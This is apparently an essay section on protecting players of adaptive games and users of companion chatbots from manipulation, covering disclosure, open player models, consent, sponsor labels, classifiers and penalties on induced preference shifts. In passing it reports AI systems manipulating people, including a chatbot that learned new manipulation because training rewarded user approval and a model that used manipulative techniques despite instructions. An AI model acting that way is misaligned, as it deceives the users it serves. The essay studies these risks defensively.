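A player who knows that a horror game times its scares to her pulse may pay attention to the software instead of the monster. Melhart and colleagues discuss a broader version of this objection to openness, which is that if a system designed to help people works better when they don't see how it works, openness could leave them worse off.

There is little evidence on enjoyment, and Foffano and Thue's *Mario Kart* experiment was too small to settle the matter.

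Designers can avoid much of the problem by telling players beforehand that the story adapts to them and saving the details for afterwards. In a horror game, they could state on the start screen that the game reads the player's pulse to time its frights, without revealing where the frights are. After the ending, the player could open a log and learn that a barrel fell at 11:40 because her pulse had just settled. Some players would probably enjoy this, much as film fans enjoy a director's commentary.

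If a storytelling system is designed to influence a decision outside the story, such as voting or paying, the player needs the explanation before making that decision rather than after the story ends. Stories with companion chatbots usually have no ending, so developers could put the explanation on a page that users can open at any time.

### Open player models

An open player model shows players what the software has inferred about them. Zhu and Seif El-Nasr (2021), in *Open Player Modeling*, describe three levels of openness:

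- Outcome: players see the result. A game like *Left 4 Dead* might tell a player that it is sending harder enemies because it rates her as highly skilled.
- Process: players see how the software reached the result, for instance through a chart that places them among groups of similar players.
- Editable: players can correct the result. In a rehabilitation game that estimates how far a patient can move a joint, a correction could prevent an injury.

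In the lighthouse story, the player might open a page that describes her as curious, impatient and fond of Ines. If she deleted "fond of Ines", the manager would have to stop using that estimate to time scenes.

Zhu and Seif El-Nasr cite studies in which students who could see a teaching program's model of them reflected more on their own learning. This is encouraging for educational games, but those programs were not designed to sell the students anything. Zhu and Seif El-Nasr also designed an open model for a puzzle game about parallel programming but had not yet validated the model.

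Some player models would mean nothing to a player. Even the designers of Yu and Riedl's software find its hidden types hard to interpret. Showing players the wordings the manager held back would be more helpful. A player who had just set off to rescue Carlos could then see that the game had given her the reason for going that she was most likely to act on, and had held back more appealing reasons for the tiger trip.

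Melhart and colleagues point out that developers can add an explanation module without rebuilding the main system, which should keep the cost down. However, a separate module's explanations might not match the manager's actual decision process, and outsiders could rarely check because studios treat their models as trade secrets. Players might also edit their profiles to get an easier game. Zhu and Seif El-Nasr also worry about privacy, especially where a model includes emotions or webcam data. They hope that open models will increase players' trust in AI, but that would be a benefit only if the software were trustworthy.

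### Consent and an off switch

In June 2024, the engineering organisation IEEE published its *Standard for Ethical considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, which applies to systems that can identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions. Its scope is broader than the EU's definition of emotion recognition because it isn't limited to biometric data. It would cover a storytelling system that detects a player's fear from a typed sentence.

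Ben Bland, who chaired the working group, wrote in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?* that the group was working on guidance about meaningful consent and limits on how companies use emotional data. He also wrote that developers should have to explain how and why a system selects this data, models people's feelings and acts on the results.

A game could ask for separate consent to measure the player's pulse, to use it to time scenes, and to keep the data after the session. The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles*, a set of guidelines for empathic technology, call for consent procedures that are "provably understandable". A developer could check this by asking test players what they had agreed to, an hour after they consented.

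An off switch for adapting to the player is technically easy to add to some drama managers. C-DraGer, the manager for *Anchorhead*, already relied more on the author's rules when its confidence in the player model was lower. Setting that confidence to zero would make it rely only on the author's rules, and the story could continue.

The switch that turns off emotion monitoring has to stop the system from inferring emotions as well as turn off the sensor. If it only disconnects the wristband, the storytelling system can still estimate the player's fear from what she types or how long she stands still. A company could also undermine the choice by making the unmonitored version dull, or by asking the player every evening to turn monitoring back on until she gives in.

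IEEE (2026) has since extended its guidance to companions and assistants. According to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, the new document makes 29 recommendations, including avoiding flattery and engagement tricks and designing "for wellbeing, not time-on-app". It is voluntary, and IEEE approved it only in February 2026, so it is too early to know whether it will change many products. McStay (2025), who is at the lab and chaired the standard's working group, asks in *Emulated Empathy* whether a voluntary standard can counter risks such as manipulation at all. The lab also offers the document to courts as evidence of what reasonable design is, so a company that ignored it might find it harder to defend its product if a user sued.

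### Sponsors and story data

Hyrynsalmi and colleagues discuss the argument that promotion inside a story should be visible. They imagine characters who recommend a product that the player then needs to proceed, and they think this could easily extend to political or religious propaganda. *America's Army*, a 2002 game made by the US Army, had already caused controversy. They also describe how in-game coins obscure how much players are spending. A label on a paid item should therefore include its price in real money.

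A game could show a sponsor's name beside a line of dialogue or an outline around a promoted object. Deciding what to mark is harder, because a novelist with strong views about the coastguard might write the same speech as a campaign would. One workable rule would be to mark a scene if an outsider paid for it or if the manager counts an effect outside the story as success, so that nobody has to judge whether Ines's words were political.

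Sponsors have a reason to resist disclosing a chatbot's instructions. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who had read the instructions thought the campaign's methods were less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A sponsor that disclosed honestly could therefore look worse than one that disclosed nothing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that disclosures should be binding and open to audit, because a campaign could otherwise misstate its purpose.

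Hyrynsalmi and colleagues warn that a platform's owner could combine a log of players' choices with a record of the adverts they clicked, then adjust the story to suit advertisers. A developer could prevent this by storing the two separately, or by deleting the player model when the story ends. Deletion is the stronger protection, because it also stops the company from selling the player model if it goes bankrupt.

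Even if a company keeps story data strictly separate from advertising, it could release two versions of a scene, compare total sales and keep the version that sold more, without linking any player's choices to an advert. Over many such tests, the story would become a better advertisement. The safeguard therefore also requires keeping advertising revenue out of the manager's goal.

### Filtering out manipulative techniques

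El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, propose that developers target the means of manipulation as well as its results. They rank six mechanisms by the risk of harm to a person's decision-making:

| Risk | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency; manipulative strategies such as fearmongering |
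| Intermediate | Seeming human; building trust and rapport; altering how people encounter a choice |
| Lower | Personalisation |

Personalisation comes last because giving someone the good reasons that matter most to them needn't impair their reasoning. But El-Sayed and colleagues add that personalisation can make the other mechanisms more effective. In the kitchen scene, for example, the software uses a profile of the player to pick the moment when her trust in Ines is greatest.

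The simplest remedy is to instruct the language model to avoid certain techniques, but this is unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro still used some manipulative techniques after Akbulut and colleagues told it not to deceive people.

Developers can also use a classifier, a program that checks each reply before the player sees it. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation. A fearmongering filter would ruin a horror story if it checked every line. It makes more sense when the story affects the player's real life, such as when she says goodbye, considers a purchase or hears a claim about real rescue boats. It would still miss manipulation that depends on the timing of an event, because it checks only the text.

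A third approach is to train the model itself by having people or other software mark down manipulative replies. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that human raters may not notice manipulation, and may even prefer a reply because it flatters them. They also suggest examining a model's internal workings, which wouldn't depend on raters' judgement. However, researchers in 2024 understood too little about large models to rely on this.

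### Changing what the manager maximises

Filtering training data leaves the incentive to manipulate in place. After Williams and colleagues filtered their travel chatbot's training data, it learned a new way to manipulate users, because training still rewarded users' approval.

Designers could reward a manager like PACE for how closely a player's emotions follow the author's target curve, instead of for time spent. Keeping a player after the curve ends would then earn no reward, so "Sleep well" would no longer count as a failure. This removes one bad incentive, but it doesn't protect players from an author who designs the curve to serve a campaign.

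Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a limit that doesn't depend on the author. Software that maximises long-term engagement has a reason to change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Their remedy is to judge each recommendation by three sets of preferences:

score = E(current) + v × E(initial) + w × E(natural)

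Here E is the engagement a recommendation would produce in someone with the given preferences. "Current" preferences are those the person has after using the software, "initial" preferences are those they started with, and "natural" preferences are those they would have developed if the software had picked items at random. The weights v and w set how strong the penalty is. A recommendation scores badly if it appeals only to preferences the software has created.

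Suppose a player visits Ines every evening, and the manager must choose between a search of the boathouse and a scene in which Ines begs the player to stay. The player enjoys searching and doesn't much like being begged, but the player model predicts that repeated pleading would make the player crave being needed. The scores are invented and out of 10.

| Preferences used | Boathouse search | Ines begs |
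|---|---|---|
| Current, after repeated scenes of that kind | 6 | 8 |
| Initial | 6 | 2 |
| Natural | 5 | 3 |
| Total, with both weights at 1 | 17 | 13 |

Without the penalty, the manager has Ines beg, because 8 is more than 6. With it, the manager chooses the search. But if both weights are below one-third, the manager still has her beg, and a company that earns money from long sessions has a reason to keep the weights low.

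In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The score based on users' initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21, and the score based on their natural preferences rose from −1.09 to 4.57. Training directly rewarded these last two scores, so their rise is unsurprising. More encouragingly, the penalty also worked when the software had to learn from users' past choices how their preferences change, as it would with real people. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers had designed the test so that manipulation would be rewarded.

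The method would need adapting for fiction. Scenes picked at random don't make a story, so a better baseline would be how players' tastes develop in a fixed version of the story. The penalty would also apply to a story that taught someone to love tragedy. Carroll and colleagues list only a few changes in preference that they trust, so they accept that their approach will sometimes penalise harmless ones.

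A penalty on changes in taste wouldn't stop the kitchen scene, which targets an opinion. A developer could add opinions to the formula, but the manager would then have to estimate each player's politics, creating the kind of profile a campaign would want. It would be safer to measure changes in opinion among groups of volunteers before release, and to remove or rewrite the scenes responsible.
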